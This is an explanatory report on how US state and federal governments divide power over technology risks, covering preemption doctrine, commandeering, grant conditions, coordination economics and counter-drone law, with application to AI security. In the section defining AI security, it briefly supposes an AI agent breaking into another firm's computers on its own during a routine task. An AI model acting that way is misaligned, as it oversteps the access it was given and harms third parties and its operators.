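# State and Federal Coordination on Technology Risk and US AI Security Policy

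## Which governments can act on a technology risk

Fifty state governments and one national government share the power to deal with dangerous technologies in the United States. Each has its own legislature, agencies and courts. When a technology turns out to be risky, a state can pass a safety law, a federal agency can write a rule under an existing statute, and Congress can pass a new law, each without asking the others first. Sometimes these actions fit together. When they don't, companies face several sets of rules, or a danger goes unaddressed because two offices each assumed the other was responsible.

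Artificial intelligence (AI) is the latest technology to raise the problem. State legislatures started passing AI laws while Congress was still debating, and the federal executive branch has tried to block some of those laws. What each of them can do depends on constitutional rules much older than AI. The Supreme Court developed those rules largely in disputes about guns, gambling, pork sales and health insurance.

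### What states and Congress may regulate

States have a general power to govern, which lawyers call the police power. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) describes it as the power to regulate for public health, safety and welfare. A state can ban a hazardous chemical or inspect factories without finding a clause in the US Constitution that permits it, as long as neither the Constitution nor a valid federal law forbids it.

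Congress, by contrast, has only the powers that the Constitution lists, and under the Tenth Amendment everything else stays with the states or the people. The most useful of these powers for technology is the power to regulate commerce among the states, which is broad but limited. As the Constitution Annotated's *Tenth Amendment* (2022) recounts, the Supreme Court in *United States v. Lopez* (1995) struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because having a gun in a school zone is not economic activity. Ten years later, in *Gonzales v. Raich*, the Court let Congress forbid growing medical marijuana within a single state because of the combined effect on the national market. Companies that train AI models and sell access to them across the country are plainly engaged in economic activity, so a federal safety law for them would have a strong constitutional basis.

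Congress can also use its war and defense powers to regulate matters that look like ordinary state business. In 1919 the Court unanimously upheld a wartime ban on liquor. Justice Louis Brandeis conceded that the federal government has no police power, but he reasoned that when Congress uses a power it does have, nobody can object merely because the result resembles a state health or morals law. By the same logic, Congress could make rules against the theft of militarily useful software, even if the rules' main benefit to most people were safety.

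Many technology risks fall within both federal and state powers. The Constitution does not assign particular technologies, such as chemicals or computers, to one level of government.

### When federal law displaces state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law prevails over state law when the two conflict. This displacement of state law is called preemption.

Congress can expressly preempt state law by saying so in a statute. The Supreme Court applied an express preemption clause in June 2026 in *Monsanto v. Durnell*, a case about the weedkiller Roundup. Durnell had sued in Missouri over the lack of a cancer warning on the label. The federal pesticide statute bars states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The Court held by 7 votes to 2 that the lawsuit amounted to such a requirement, even though Missouri's legislature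 had not passed a warning rule, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A preemption clause can block claims for damages as well as state statutes, so it can determine whether injured people get compensation.

Preemption can also be implied. In field preemption, federal regulation is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that courts conclude Congress left no room for the states. Nuclear safety is one such field. In conflict preemption, the state law fails because nobody could obey both it and federal law, or because it obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Even a carefully drafted preemption clause doesn't rule out implied preemption. The Congressional Research Service cites *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), in which the Supreme Court held that federal car-safety rules blocked some lawsuits that the statute's preemption clause did not cover.

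Congress can also protect certain state laws from preemption with a provision called a savings clause. The clause's effect depends heavily on its exact wording (Duke University, 2022).

States can add stricter requirements to a federal law if Congress writes it as a minimum standard, often called a floor, but not if Congress writes it as an exclusive rule. Suppose Congress requires a yearly inspection of every warehouse that stores large lithium batteries, and one state wants an inspection every six months. Under a minimum standard, the state may require the extra inspection but may not excuse any warehouse from the yearly one. Under an exclusive rule, the extra requirement is void, and warehouses in that state need only one inspection a year, like those in the rest of the country.

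Supporters of broad preemption want uniform rules, and they trust expert federal agencies more than fifty legislatures and many juries. Opponents value policy experiments and governments closer to the voters. *The Future of AI Is in the States* (Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues, 2023) finds merit in both positions in the case of self-driving cars. Companies pay to learn and comply with each state's rules, but states can try out policies, copy one another and fix early mistakes before Congress adopts a national policy. The paper also cautions that, because Congress is gridlocked, even a successful experiment may never become national law.

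It is hard to predict how the courts would treat a state AI security law. Judges sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace state safety laws unless it made that purpose clear, but the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently. It has also suggested that the presumption is weaker where the federal government has long had a significant presence, as in shipping. A state would defend its AI law as a public safety measure, while opponents would argue that it concerns national security. Party is not a reliable guide to the justices' votes either. In *Hencely v. Fluor*, a preemption case from April 2026, Clarence Thomas wrote for a six-justice majority that included Sonia Sotomayor, Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, while three other conservatives dissented. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Thomas Assigns Himself A Majority Opinion* (2026) attributed the split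 to the subject matter.

### Congress cannot order states to run its program

Congress may regulate companies directly, but it may not require state governments to regulate them. Lawyers call this limit the rule against commandeering, and it rests on three cases.

In *New York v. United States* (1992), which concerned radioactive waste, the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot order states to enact or administer a federal regulatory program. New York's representatives had helped work out the statute, but the Court held that their consent made no difference. *Printz v. United States* (1997) extended the rule to individual officers, holding that Congress could not make local police run background checks on handgun buyers. The law professor Steve Vladeck explains in *121. Spending, Coercion, and Commandeering* that state courts are an exception, because the Supremacy Clause binds state judges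 to apply federal law. State and local police and regulators may choose whether to help enforce federal law.

The case with the most direct bearing on AI is *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal statute that barred states from authorizing sports gambling. The Court held that forbidding a legislature to pass a law is as much a command as requiring it to pass one. The Constitution Annotated lists the Court's reasons for the rule against such commands. The rule protects liberty by keeping a balance between state and federal government, lets voters see whom to credit or blame for a policy, and stops Congress from passing the costs of regulation to the states.

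Under *Murphy*, Congress can still preempt state law, but a preemption provision must rest on a power the Constitution gives Congress, and it must regulate private actors. It can do this by imposing duties on them or by giving them a federal right to be free of state regulation. A statute that told state legislatures to pass no AI laws would therefore be vulnerable to a court challenge. A statute that gave AI developers a right to operate without state rules on a given subject could have nearly the same practical effect and would be far more likely to survive.

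The rule also did not stop Congress from limiting the sale of drivers' personal data by state motor vehicle departments. The Court upheld those limits in *Reno v. Condon* (2000) because Congress was regulating states as owners of databases, alongside private resellers. By the same reasoning, a federal rule on how any large organization must secure its AI systems could bind state agencies.

### Conditions on federal money

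Congress can't order states to take part, so it often pays them. A state that accepts a federal grant also accepts its conditions. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court let Congress tie highway money to a drinking age of 21. The National Constitution Center explains that the Court did so because the money and the condition both served safe interstate travel.

The Congressional Research Service (2026) identifies four constitutional limits on the conditions Congress can attach to federal funding for states. States must have clear notice of the condition. The condition must bear some relation to the federal interest in the program, and it must not be coercive. Congress also can't use it to make a state do something the Constitution forbids. Courts have interpreted the relatedness requirement loosely, so most of the serious argument is about coercion.

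The Supreme Court has only once found that a condition on federal funding went too far. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), states that refused to expand Medicaid, the health insurance program for people with low incomes, stood to lose their existing Medicaid money, which was a substantial part of their budgets. Chief Justice John Roberts also thought the expansion was so different in kind from the old program that states could not have anticipated it when they joined. A modest new grant for, say, state cybersecurity offices would raise neither problem. A threat to withdraw large existing grants from states over their AI laws would invite comparison with the Medicaid case.

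Congress holds the spending power, so a president needs authority from Congress to add conditions to a grant. In testimony before a Senate subcommittee in March, Vladeck (2026) questioned whether conditions that the administration had imposed by executive order alone were constitutional.

### State laws that reach beyond the state

The Constitution puts some limit on state laws that burden trade with other states, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Courts infer this limit, called the dormant Commerce Clause, from Congress's power over commerce. A strong version of this limit would threaten almost any state law on AI models, since developers sell the same model everywhere.

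The dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine that limits states' power to burden interstate commerce, is fairly weak in its current form. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), farmers challenged a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, wherever the farm was. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost fell on people outside the state. The farmers admitted that the law treated Californian and out-of-state producers alike, but argued that a state law is almost automatically invalid if in practice it controls commerce elsewhere. The Supreme Court refused to adopt that rule, noting that virtually all state laws have effects beyond their borders. The doctrine mainly bans protectionism, and California wasn't protecting a local industry.

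Challengers can still make a narrower argument under the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which allows a court to strike down an evenhanded law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with the local benefits. The farmers lost on this point too, but the justices could not agree why. Neil Gorsuch, Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett thought no court could weigh the treatment of pigs against the costs to farmers, though Barrett accepted that the burden on trade was substantial. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted in *Supreme Court Holds That California Pork Regulations Do Not Violate the Dormant Commerce Clause* that a majority of the Court still supported the balancing test. An AI developer could argue that its burden is worse than a farmer's because a farm can raise some pigs to California's standard and sell the rest elsewhere, while developers do not want to train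 a separate model for each state. The administration's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws relies partly on this doctrine, and Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) anticipated significant obstacles in court.

### Divisions inside the federal government

There is disorder within the federal government as well as among the fifty states. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has documented the federal disorder for years. GAO's *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015) defines fragmentation as more than one federal agency, or more than one part of an agency, working on the same broad national need when there is room to improve the service. Overlap means that programs have similar goals, activities or beneficiaries. Duplication means that they do the same things or serve the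 same people in the same way.

GAO wrote these definitions for federal programs but notes that analysts can adapt its method to federal, state and local programs together. Across levels of government, fragmentation means that several governments or agencies act on the same risk without an agreed division of work. GAO accepts that a large or complicated problem may need several agencies, so fragmentation isn't always a fault.

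According to GAO's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), thirteen agencies work against consumer scams with no national strategy and no shared effort to measure how common scams are. The federal health department runs one program that prepares state and local health departments for emergencies and another that prepares hospitals. It has no formal mechanism to coordinate the two, though it had such mechanisms before 2020. In 2019, GAO also urged the agencies that coordinate research on quantum computing and synthetic biology to agree on who was responsible for what.

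Congress is also divided, since AI concerns the separate Senate committees that handle commerce, the judiciary, the armed services and homeland security. In 2023 the Senate's majority leader, Chuck Schumer, set up a bipartisan working group of four senators, which held nine forums with outside experts. Its May 2024 roadmap returned topics to the committees for consideration, according to the policy group Center Forward (2026). Congress has also been slower than the agencies to act on GAO's advice. By March 2026 agencies had fully carried out 74 percent of GAO's recommendations to them since 2011, while Congress had fully addressed 43 percent of the matters put to it. Those figures cover cost savings of every sort, so they only roughly indicate how well either deals with fragmentation.

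### What AI security covers

AI security means protecting against the theft of AI models, their use in serious attacks, and harmful actions by AI systems that their operators did not intend. Examples include a foreign intelligence service copying a company's model, a criminal group using a model to break into a water utility, and an AI agent getting into another firm's computers on its own while carrying out a routine task.

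The concern centers on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Legislators need a threshold that companies can check for themselves, and several laws and bills base it on the amount of computation used in training. The Next Web (2026) described a Republican state legislator's bill that applied only to developers using at least 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. Training computation is an imperfect proxy for danger because better training methods can produce a more capable model with less computation.

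Most state law on AI extends work that states have done for generations in consumer protection and civil rights. *Technology Federalism* (Kohler, 2025) counted nineteen states with comprehensive consumer privacy laws, most of which also regulate automated decisions about people. Utah requires a chatbot to disclose that it is not human when a user asks. Colorado passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI systems that affect access to jobs, loans or housing. Child safety is another traditional area of state law, and MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that the December 2025 order exempts it.

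States have a less familiar role in security, where harm may cross every border and the federal government holds much of the relevant intelligence, but they have still claimed one. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risks in 2024, he rejected the idea that the state had no role in addressing the technology's national security implications. "A California-only approach may well be warranted," he wrote, especially if Congress did not act. The boundary between security and the states' more familiar roles matters most when Congress drafts a preemption clause. A clause that covered all state laws on "artificial intelligence" could override Utah's chatbot rule along with any state requirement to guard a frontier model against theft.

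## Why governments facing the same risk respond separately

States and federal agencies are free to agree on who will do what about a new danger, but often they don't. Some of this is bureaucratic failure, but competent officials acting in good faith also fail to coordinate. Those who decide on a safety measure are often not those who gain or lose most from it, and officials may have different information or goals. A remedy for one of these causes may do nothing for another. For example, a shared emergency plan won't help two governments that disagree about whether there is an emergency.

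### Harm that crosses state lines

Economists usually begin with the case for local decisions. Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, argued that a central government struggles to fit public services to each place because it doesn't know what people there want or what the service costs there. Even if it did, political pressure for equal treatment would push it toward providing the same service everywhere. Oates therefore favored the lowest level of government whose territory includes both the benefits and the costs. A city can decide how often to sweep its streets because its own residents pay for the sweeping and benefit from it.

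The argument for local responsibility fails when a policy's benefits or costs fall outside the jurisdiction that sets it. As the economist Koethenbuerger summarizes Oates's formal version from 1972, responsibilities should be local if centralizing them saves no money and one jurisdiction's choices don't affect others. Technology risks often break both conditions. If a harm would mostly fall elsewhere, a state that weighs only its own costs and benefits will spend too little on preventing it.

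The usual remedy is a matching grant, in which the central government pays a share of whatever the local government spends. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, explain that the share should rise with the portion of the benefit that outsiders receive. Without such a grant, the choice is between local and central control. They describe a model by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate in which two communities want different amounts of a public service. Local control is better when little of the benefit crosses the border, because each community gets the amount it wants, and central control is better when a lot of it does. In a few other models, communities solve the problem by voluntarily paying one another, but Agrawal and colleagues suspect that these are special cases.

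A state can also regulate too much rather than too little, because some of the costs of its rules fall on other states. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, point out that states know their own economies well but cannot easily determine or account for what a local rule costs the nation. They consider the case for federal regulation strongest for AI model development, because development is expensive, serving one more customer is cheap, and developers sell much the same product everywhere. They see more value in local rules for uses of AI such as screening mortgage applications or driving cars.

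### Different knowledge and different goals

The federal government can detect some dangers that states can't, because it has intelligence on foreign hackers and can gather rare specialists in one place, as it has with the thousands of scientists at the Food and Drug Administration. State and local officials know which hospital still runs old software and which water utility has one part-time technician. If the two levels of government don't share what they know, a state legislature may write a rule against the wrong threat, and a federal agency may send warnings to offices that have no staff to act on them.

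Better information doesn't settle a disagreement about goals. One governor may want AI companies to build in the state, while a neighboring governor gets none of the jobs and worries about attacks on the power grid. Federal officials may care most about staying ahead of China. All of them can say they support "AI safety" without sharing a goal, meaning an outcome they have all agreed to pursue and can check. An example would be that no frontier developer has a model stolen this year.

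Oates doubted that states often weaken their rules to compete for investment, a commonly feared outcome that economists call a race to the bottom. When the Reagan administration handed some environmental responsibilities to the states in the 1980s, a handful of studies looked for weaker pollution control. None found it, and some found signs of a race to the top. This is only partly reassuring about AI security, because the victims of a stolen AI model may live anywhere, while people who live near a dirty factory can vote against the officials who allowed it.

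Party rivalry makes agreement harder still. Agrawal and colleagues note that political polarization and gridlock have moved some policy to the states, as when state legislators proposed wealth taxes after federal proposals failed. Fu and Phillips-Robins report that in the 2025 debate, several Republicans who supported blocking state AI laws argued that a few large Democratic states should not decide the nation's AI policy. An official can also win votes by refusing to cooperate with the other party, and so has a reason to reject even a plan that would make the state's own residents safer.

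### Gaps that each body leaves to another

Sometimes no government acts on a risk. The law professor William Buzbee explained this in 2003 with the idea of a "regulatory commons." He adapted the tragedy of the commons, in which herders overgraze a shared field because none of them bears the full cost, to explain neglect. When many governments could deal with a danger and none clearly has to, each has a weak incentive to take it on. A government that acts spends its own money and makes enemies, while the credit is spread among many governments or goes to none. Citizens don't know whom to press for action, and officials can plausibly say that someone else is responsible.

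Buzbee's theory helps explain how a problem can get too much regulation and too little at the same time. Several agencies may compete over the visible and popular part, such as chatbots that harm children, and neglect a duller part, such as checking whether a county has a backup when its AI-run dispatch system fails. Drones long posed a similar problem because local police could spot one over a stadium but lacked federal authority to bring it down. A law may be able to close such a gap without new spending by naming the responsible office, giving it the legal power to act, and requiring it to report publicly on what it did.

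### When a neighbor's safety affects your own

Two states can want the same thing and still fail to achieve it. The economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal showed how in *Interdependent Security* (2003). In one of their examples, an airline can screen every bag its own passengers check in and still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from a less careful airline.

The same reasoning applies to two states with connected computer systems. Each state can pay *c* to protect itself. A state that doesn't pay suffers a direct attack with probability *p* and loses *L*. An unprotected neighbor passes on the loss with probability *q*, and the state's own defenses can't stop this because the attack arrives through a trusted connection. A state can lose *L* only once. With *L* = 100, *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.3, one state's expected costs are as follows.

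| This state | Its neighbor | Expected cost | If *c* = 17 | If *c* = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protects | Protects | *c* | 17 | 25 |
| Doesn't protect | Protects | *pL* | 20 | 20 |
| Protects | Doesn't protect | *c* + *qL* | 47 | 55 |
| Doesn't protect | Doesn't protect | *pL* + (1−*p*)*qL* | 44 | 44 |

If the neighbor protects itself, protection is worth buying when *c* is below *pL*, which is 20. If the neighbor doesn't, the state compares the last two rows, and protection is worth buying only when *c* is below *p*(1−*q*)*L*, which is 14. The second limit is lower because a state that buys protection may still suffer the loss through its neighbor.

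When protection costs 17, each state's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If both protect themselves, each pays 17, and a state that dropped out would face an expected loss of 20. If neither does, each faces an expected loss of 44, and a state that started alone would raise its own cost to 47. Both outcomes are stable, although the second is much worse. This is a coordination problem, in which each government would do its part if it expected the others to do theirs. The remedy is assurance, for example a common standard with a joint starting date and audits that both states can read. A small subsidy can also work. If the federal government pays one state slightly more than 3, protection costs that state less than 14, so it will buy protection whatever its neighbor does. The neighbor can then see that the first state is protected and will pay the full 17 for its own protection.

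If protection costs 25, assurance that the other state will pay isn't enough. Both states would be better off if both paid, since each would bear 25 instead of 44. But a state saves 5 by not paying if its neighbor has paid, and even more if its neighbor hasn't, so neither protects itself. This is a cooperation problem, in which each government gains by not paying even when the others pay.

In this case, someone has to change the costs. A matching grant that covers more than 20 percent of the bill would keep both states protecting once both had started. A grant of more than 44 percent, or a large enough penalty, would make protection worthwhile for each state whatever its neighbor did. Congress can't order states to run a protection program, so it would have to bind private companies directly or attach conditions to federal money. If protection cost more than 44, both states would be better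 off living with the risk, so a federal mandate would make them worse off.

All of this assumes that the states agree about what they stand to lose. Suppose that protection costs 17 again, but one state thinks an attack would cost it only 30. With no protection anywhere, it expects to lose 13.2, so it would rather nobody paid. Its neighbor still puts the loss at 100 and would pay 17 if it had a protected partner. Without one, it doesn't pay either and faces an expected loss of 44. A joint starting date would not help here. Evidence about the danger might persuade the doubtful state, or a payment might get it to participate, but neither is likely to work on a state that considers the safeguard itself harmful, for instance because it expects the rule to drive away its largest employer.

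The model also assumes that the probabilities are known and fixed, but for attacks that use AI they are neither. Attackers look for easy targets, so one state's defenses may send criminals to a neighboring state. The first state would then have reason to spend more on defense than its neighbor would like.

### Weakest links and best shots

How much one government's effort matters also depends on how the efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, noted that economists had usually added up everyone's contributions to a public good, a benefit that everyone shares, and described two other possibilities. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contribution provides. Hirshleifer's example was a low-lying island where each resident builds a stretch of the sea wall, so the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. Under the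 best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several anti-missile batteries fire at a single incoming missile and one hit is enough.

People are less tempted to leave the work to others in a weakest-link case, such as building a sea wall, because anyone who neglects their section is flooded too. The temptation is strong in a best-shot case, where a second success adds nothing. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested these predictions in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, with players who chose their contributions one after another. As predicted, free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule.

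The defense of connected local systems is close to the weakest-link case. If fifty counties share a network and an attacker can reach all of them through any one, spending another million dollars on the best-defended county adds very little protection. The money should go to the county with the worst defenses, perhaps along with a technician who can help spend it well. The comparison holds only to the extent that the systems are connected. If two water utilities have no link between them, the security of one doesn't depend on the other's defenses.

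Testing a frontier model is closer to the best-shot case. A developer sells the same model in Ohio and Oregon, so a test showing that the model can help someone build a biological weapon is useful to both states. Fifty small state laboratories would compete for the same few experts and might all miss what a single good laboratory would find. This favors concentrating money and expertise in one place, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's body for testing AI models. But someone has to assign and fund the work, or everyone may wait for someone else to do it. The laboratory also has to share its results with the states for them to benefit.

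Theft of frontier models is a weakest-link problem among developers. A foreign intelligence service that would settle for any frontier model will target the developer with the poorest security. A state law that covers only developers with offices in that state could leave that developer out.

### What the pandemic measured

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, state and local governments ordered people to shelter in place at different times, or not at all, which gave researchers a rare chance to measure how one state's policy affects another. *Interdependence and the cost of uncoordinated responses to COVID-19* (Holtz, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) used location data from more than 20 million phones to study movement in 2,502 counties from March 1 to April 18, 2020. The study compared how movement changed in counties under an order with how it changed in counties that had none at the time. It then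 added orders in force elsewhere to the analysis, giving more weight to places whose residents often visited the county or had many Facebook friends there.

In the estimate that ignored other places, an order appeared to cut the number of locations people visited by 6 percent. In the estimate that included them, orders in all other states cut that number by 13 percent. Orders in about 36 percent of a state's peer states reduced movement as much as the state's own order did. Distance mattered less than one might expect, and movement in Florida responded most to New York's policy.

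Part of the effect came from people copying their friends. When friends elsewhere visited 3 percent fewer places for reasons unrelated to local policy, such as rain, people in the county being studied visited 5.6 percent fewer. Travel also undermined orders when only one of two counties had issued one. Trips from the county with the order to the other rose by 0.55 percent, while trips between the two fell by 0.51 percent if both had orders.

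Holtz and colleagues put these estimates into a simple model in which each state has a target for reducing movement, but restrictions reduce its welfare. Without coordination, a strict state has to restrict its residents more than it would like, to make up for a lax one. In the worst cases, the states' combined welfare was 69 percent lower than with full coordination. This is a modeled loss, not an observed one, and it depends on the model's assumptions as well as the data. Coordination made little difference when spillovers were small or restrictions did little to reduce welfare. The study measured movement, not illness, and its main estimates didn't control for deaths or hospital admissions, which may have affected when governments acted.

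Three of the same researchers addressed part of that objection in a follow-up, *Interdependent program evaluation* (Zhao, Holtz and Aral, 2021), which controlled for cases, deaths and unemployment. They still found that a state's own closure reduced movement by 3 to 4 percent, while closures in all other states reduced it by a further 8 to 14 percent. A state's own reopening raised movement by 2 to 3 percent, and reopening everywhere else raised it by 12 to 21 percent.

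These studies are good evidence that a state can misjudge the effects of its own policy if it ignores other states' policies. Their percentages don't apply to AI, because software doesn't spread the way habits do among friends. The direction of the effect may also differ. A shelter order in one state left people elsewhere free to go out, but if one state makes a developer protect its model from theft, customers in every state benefit, because the developer has only one such model to guard. One large state acting alone could therefore achieve more in AI security than it could in a pandemic, but it could also impose more of the burden on people who never voted for the law. A state that regulates how local businesses use AI may push some of that business across state lines, much as one-sided shelter orders did with travel.

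### The case for overlap and resistance

Many scholars of government disagree that separate action is mainly a failure. The political scientist Martin Landau opened a 1969 article with an airliner that had landed safely with a damaged rudder. The pilot had compensated with other features of the aircraft, and Landau argued that such backups make planes reliable and that public agencies need them too. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he warned that an organization with only the minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors.

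Suppose a federal laboratory and a state auditor each miss one dangerous model in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one dangerous model in a hundred will get past both. But if both rely on the developer's own test results, they will tend to miss the same models, and the second check will add expense but little protection. This argument therefore supports a state audit that uses its own methods far better than it supports a second form asking for the same information.

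A second reviewer can also lead the first to work less hard. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, noted that earlier work had taken each agency's behavior as given, which left out rivalry between agencies and the temptation to leave the work to others. Ting's model therefore lets agencies choose how hard to work and have different goals from their political superiors. Neither problem arises with airplane parts, since a backup rudder control doesn't become less reliable because the main one is working.

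Justice Brandeis offered another defense of separate action in his dissent in *New State Ice v. Liebmann* (1932), which Wu quotes at the start of *Techno-Federalism*. Brandeis praised the freedom of a single state to serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country." That is close to Oates's condition that one jurisdiction's choices shouldn't affect others. Trying out a disclosure form for developers puts almost nobody outside the state at risk, but inviting developers to test dangerous models without safeguards would endanger neighboring states. Governments learn little even from harmless experiments unless someone compares the results.

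States can also improve federal policy by resisting it. *Uncooperative Federalism* (Bulman-Pozen and Gerken, 2009) argued that helping to carry out federal programs can itself give a state the power to dissent. It observed that scholars had seen states either as independent rivals of Washington or as loyal helpers. One of its examples is states that helped carry out the Patriot Act, the surveillance law passed after the September 11 attacks, but refused to enforce the parts they considered unconstitutional. In a post on the law blog Balkinization (2009), Gerken added the example of California's environmental policy, arguing that the state had moved national policy because it helped administer a federal scheme, not because it had independent regulatory power.

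This resistance is valuable when the federal government is wrong. A state official who works with a federal AI testing program would be well placed to notice if the program was ignoring a danger, and would be hard to dismiss as an uninformed outsider. The same official could also obstruct a sound program for political gain, and the theory offers no simple way to tell in advance which is happening. It helps if officials give their reasons publicly, because other states and the courts can then judge whether the objection is justified.

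Overlap is most useful when a missed danger would be catastrophic, the checks are truly independent, and there is time to resolve a disagreement, as there is when an AI model has not yet been released. It does the most harm when several authorities give instructions at once about something already moving. A second air traffic controller with different rules, for example, would make a flight more dangerous. In the 1950s, military and civilian aircraft shared American skies under separate rules, and after a series of fatal collisions Congress created a single aviation agency in 1958, as Fu and Phillips-Robins recount.

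Governments can also share enforcement without each writing its own rules. When Congress took over nutrition labels around 1990, food companies wanted one national label, and state leaders feared that weak federal rules and distant enforcement would leave shoppers unprotected. Congress wrote tough federal rules and let the states enforce them but not change them. Manufacturers could print one label nationwide, and states could still act against companies that federal inspectors had missed.

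## Drones and Chinese apps: state and federal security measures compared

Until December 2025, local police had almost no lawful way to stop dangerous drones. Congress then allowed them to act if they follow rules written by federal agencies, an arrangement similar to the one for nutrition labels. Many states took their own measures against Chinese-made drones and apps, and the dispute there was about how far a state could go.

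### Why local police could not stop a drone

Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting down a small quadcopter can violate the same statute that protects airliners. The Department of Justice (2020) and three other federal agencies warned in a joint advisory that a police department might violate laws on aircraft piracy and computer hacking by taking over a drone's controls. Jamming the drone's satellite navigation might violate a ban on interfering with satellites. Detecting drones with radar or cameras raised few legal problems, but equipment that reads the radio traffic between a drone and its pilot could violate wiretapping laws.

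Congress had exempted the Departments of Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security from these laws for limited purposes, but it had not exempted city police. Lawyers disagreed about how much the laws prohibited, and Fox Rothschild's *Counter Drone Technology Coming to Your Town* (2026) called the Justice Department's analysis "cursory and flawed." But few police chiefs would risk federal prosecution to find out, so the uncertainty deterred them almost as much as a ban would have.

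The federal agencies were too small to cover the whole country. According to *Playbook or Rental*, from the think tank CSIS, stadiums and other venues have asked the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security for help against drones 121,000 times since 2018 and received it 77 times. The National Football League recorded about a dozen drone incursions at its stadiums in the 2017 season and 2,845 incidents in 2023. Local governments wanted to act, but the law reserved the job for the federal agencies. This differs from the neglect Buzbee described, in which each government leaves a problem to the others. A federal proposal, the *Domestic Counter Unmanned Aircraft Systems National Action Plan Legislative Proposal* (2022), would have let any police agency use equipment to detect and track drones, but Congress did not grant that power until three years later.

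In late 2024, people in New Jersey and nearby states reported thousands of mysterious drones at night. Governor Phil Murphy wrote to the Biden administration that existing law left state and local police "hamstrung," as WHYY reported in *New Jersey governor wants more federal resources for probe into drone sightings*. Drone activity closed one New York airport's runways for about an hour, and Governor Kathy Hochul asked Congress to give local police more authority to investigate. A Connecticut senator wanted the drones shot down, according to Fortune (2024).

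The FBI received more than 5,000 tips, which produced about 100 leads. Federal agencies found nothing anomalous and no risk to security or public safety, Thomas (2024) reported in *Drone updates*. They concluded that people had seen lawful drones, ordinary planes, helicopters and stars. Detection equipment in New Jersey also found "little to no evidence" of a threat, according to WHYY's *Drone detectors in New Jersey have found 'little or no evidence'*.

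Some of the lights were passenger planes, so the sightings were a poor argument for letting local police shoot drones down and a better one for letting them identify what was in the sky. A sheriff with good sensors and access to flight data might have explained many of the reports the same night.

### What the SAFER SKIES Act changed

Congress included the SAFER SKIES Act in the annual defense act for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025. A stand-alone Senate version, the *SAFER SKIES Act* (2025), had two Democratic and two Republican sponsors.

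The act covers state, local, tribal and territorial police and correctional agencies. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*, they may respond when a drone poses a credible threat to people, large public events, critical infrastructure or prisons. Trained officers may track the drone, warn its pilot, jam it, take control of it or, if necessary, destroy it. The owners of stadiums and power plants did not gain this authority. The attorney general must tell Congress whether police can fully protect critical infrastructure and, if they can't, how to extend the authority to its owners.

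The Justice and Homeland Security departments issued detailed rules in July 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) describes two certifications. Officers can take a free online course to earn the certification for detecting drones and warning pilots. Certification to jam, seize or destroy drones requires two weeks at an FBI training center in Alabama, with a shorter program for officers who work only at prisons. An officer with only the online certification may not bring down a drone even in an emergency, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026).

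An agency that plans to bring down drones at an event must notify the FBI 30 days ahead and submit a signed plan at least a week before. It must alert air traffic control within about five minutes of switching on its equipment and report within 48 hours of stopping or confiscating a drone. It generally has to delete intercepted communications within 180 days. An agency that knowingly skips the required coordination can be fined up to $100,000 per violation or lose its authority.

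These deadlines work much better for a planned event, such as a football match, than for a drone that appears over a reservoir without warning. Prisons and critical infrastructure sites can get standing plans lasting up to a year, which helps if police already know what they need to protect.

Congress removed a legal obstacle to state participation and did not have to order any state to take part. A separate 2025 budget law provided $500 million for state and local counter-drone equipment. The first $250 million went to the places hosting the 2026 World Cup, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency awarded it 25 days after the application deadline. The rest is for a program open to every state and territory. The SAFER SKIES Act also lets police spend money from two existing Justice Department grant programs on approved equipment. Local authority to act against drones expires at the end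 of 2031 unless Congress renews it.

### The World Cup

The men's soccer World Cup ran from June 11 to July 19, 2026, with 78 matches in 11 American cities. The new rules took effect on July 1, so local officers could not use their new authority for almost three weeks of the tournament. To cover this gap, the federal government deputized about 60 state and local graduates of the FBI course as temporary federal officers. They could act only under federal supervision. The FBI was in command in Los Angeles, Miami and New York, and parts of the Department of Homeland Security were in the other eight cities.

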